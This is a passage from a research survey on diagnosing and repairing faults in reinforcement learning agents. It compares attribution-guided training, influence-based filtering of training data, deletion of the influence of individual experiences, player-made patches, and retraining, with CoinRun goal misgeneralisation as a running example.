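On a standard pendulum swing-up task, where returns are negative and higher is better, the two versions of the method averaged −140 and −142 over ten training runs. The same method with uniform weights averaged −693. Two widely used algorithms, SAC and PPO, averaged −161 and −205. Attribution-based weights clearly helped this kind of actor, but its advantage over SAC is small compared with the variation between runs.

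The comparison with uniform weights also doesn't show that Shapley values were necessary. The pendulum's angular velocity has a range about eight times as wide as those of the other two inputs, so it dominates the similarity under uniform weights unless the inputs are rescaled. Weights chosen by a simpler method might correct this just as well.

Computing the credits took relatively little time. On the most complex task, a simulated four-legged robot, the method reached its target in 508 to 876 seconds on a CPU, while PPO took 4,130 seconds and SAC 10,288 on a GPU. SAC was the fastest on the pendulum.

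Neither method repairs a diagnosed fault. Both use the agent's own attributions to decide what it should attend to, without outside information about which cues are legitimate. In Pong, the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height almost perfectly, so attribution-guided training could strengthen the agent's reliance on the paddle. One could test this by training an agent this way with the hint pixels from the earlier Atari experiment and checking whether it relies on them more or less than an ordinary agent does.

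### Filtering what the agent learns from

Attribution can also assign credit to training experience instead of inputs. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agent. In each round of PPO, the agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then updates the policy on the recorded steps. The agent plays the next round with the new policy, so an experience changes both the policy and the experiences that follow, which makes its full influence very hard to trace. Hu and colleagues therefore measure influence only within a single round.

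Let $f(\theta)$ be a measure of how well a policy with weights $\theta$ favours actions that turned out better than expected. The influence of record $z_i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

where $L$ is the PPO objective for that record and the sum covers the updates in the round that use it. The product is positive if learning from the record pushes the weights in a direction that raises $f$, and negative if it pushes them the other way. For example, if the gradient of $f$ is (1, 2), a record with the gradient (2, 1) scores 4 and a record with (−3, 1) scores −1.

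The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, some poor moves had positive estimates and some good moves had negative ones. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by replaying the game many times from the same positions.

In every round, Hu and colleagues discarded some of the records with negative influence. Across six environments, this matched the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, and final performance was higher in almost every environment. Discarding a similar share of records at random made training worse, so the choice of records mattered. The scores took little time to compute, and the smaller updates offset that time. However, each result is an average of only three training runs, and Hu and colleagues report only the best of several filtering rates for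 each environment.

The filter removes misleading records, but it can't detect a spurious correlation. In CoinRun's ordinary levels, running to the right-hand end does lead to the coin, so the records that teach this habit have accurate advantage estimates and the filter would probably keep them. The measure $f$ also uses the agent's own advantage estimates, so it can fail if most of them are wrong.

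Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, come closer to repairing an existing agent. Retraining the agent without each experience in turn, to measure that experience's influence, usually takes too much computation. Their method estimates the influence with less computation and can also delete it from the agent. They used it to delete the influence of harmful experiences from agents that performed badly, and report significant improvements.

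#### Bad experiences can be good lessons

The harmful experiences are not necessarily the ones in which something went wrong. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) tested this on a simulated car that had to drive around a loop with junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Instead of a neural network, the agent used a table with one value for each combination of situation and action, so the researchers could replay its training log exactly, leaving out or changing any update.

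The experiment compared the original agent with two altered versions, one that skipped every update involving an event such as a collision or leaving the road, and one that kept those updates but removed the penalty. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal in the three stages of training where the changes had a clear effect.

| Stage | Original | Bad experiences skipped | Only the penalties removed |
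|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the pedestrian stage, the difference between 34 and 32 could easily be due to chance. Removing only the penalties was at least as harmful as skipping the experiences, because the car still learned that a dangerous action moved it forward, but not that the action was dangerous.

Irfan and colleagues also traced single decisions. In one situation near a junction, the agent preferred steering left and braking to driving straight on, by a margin of 6.14 in estimated return. In training episode 435, driving straight on there had taken the car off the road. Without the one update from that experience, the agent would have preferred driving straight on by 1.49. With the update but without its penalty, it would still have preferred steering left and braking, but by only 0.48.

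These deletions impaired the agent, although the same tool could test a proposed repair before anyone retrains the agent. The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the full task, but Irfan and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the same number of ordinary updates. They also trained each stage only once. A replay keeps the log fixed, whereas an agent trained without penalties would have tried different actions and met different situations. The replay is exact only for an agent that uses a table, so a deep agent would need approximate methods like the two above.

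### Patches from players

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) was an early attempt to connect explanation directly to repair. Its bot plays a clone of Super Mario Bros., and a player can pause the game to ask, for example, why the bot didn't jump. The bot answers with a template sentence that names two features common in similar situations. The player then edits the sentence to say which features matter, which action to try and what the goal should be. The system practises for 5 to 30 seconds in a small environment of that kind and copies the resulting policy to every situation with the chosen features.

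Thirteen people, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, used the system on a level designed to expose three faults. Twelve got the bot to finish the level, and the repairs took 25 minutes on average. Only eight could make every change they wanted, because the bot's description of the game was too limited. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also warn that patches with conflicting goals can produce unwanted behaviour in similar situations.

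The study compared the patches with retraining under a changed reward. Training each of the eight new bots took three to seven hours. Two fixed none of the faults, and the other six fixed all but one. This favours the patches, but the players had an advantage because they could watch the bot fail and choose the exact situation for it to practise. The study also had no group that made patches without seeing explanations, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed.

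### Would retraining work better?

The obvious alternative to all these methods is to correct the environment and retrain the agent. Unlike deleting a direction, retraining can add a missing skill. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels cut goal misgeneralisation to about a third. The designers didn't have to find a coin detector or connect it to the policy, because training could develop both once some levels rewarded the agent for following the coin instead of running to the end.

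Further training also has drawbacks. Someone has to know which cue to vary and be able to build levels that vary it. The training takes time, and the agent may lose skills it had before. Training also changes the whole network, so earlier diagnoses of its features may no longer apply.

| Method | Keeps the trained weights? | Where the better behaviour comes from | Uses attribution? | Compared with |
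|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing activations in flight | Yes | Skills the policy already has | No | Other edits |
| Deleting a concept | No | New training without the concept | No | Agents trained with the concept |
| Attribution-guided training | No | Training that favours influential inputs | Yes, to inputs | Other training algorithms |
| Filtering experience with PPO | No | Training with fewer misleading records | Yes, to training records | Ordinary and random filtering |
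| Players' patches | Replaces part of the policy | Brief practice chosen by a player | A simple form | Training with a changed reward |

None of these comparisons is between repairing a finished deep agent and retraining it in a corrected environment. The published CoinRun agent that runs past moved coins would be a good test case. One group of researchers could try to repair it by editing weights or activations, and another could continue its training with the coin moved in 2% of levels. Both groups would get the same number of game steps and the same number of working hours. A third copy of the agent should train for equally long on ordinary levels, to check whether extra training alone makes a difference.

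The researchers would then count how often each agent reaches a moved coin and how often it still completes ordinary levels. They should also test a change that neither group prepared for, such as an end wall the character can walk through, because a repair might only replace one shortcut with another. Some editors should choose their targets without attribution, for example by picking the channels that respond most strongly to coins. If their edits worked just as well, attribution would have added nothing to the repair.
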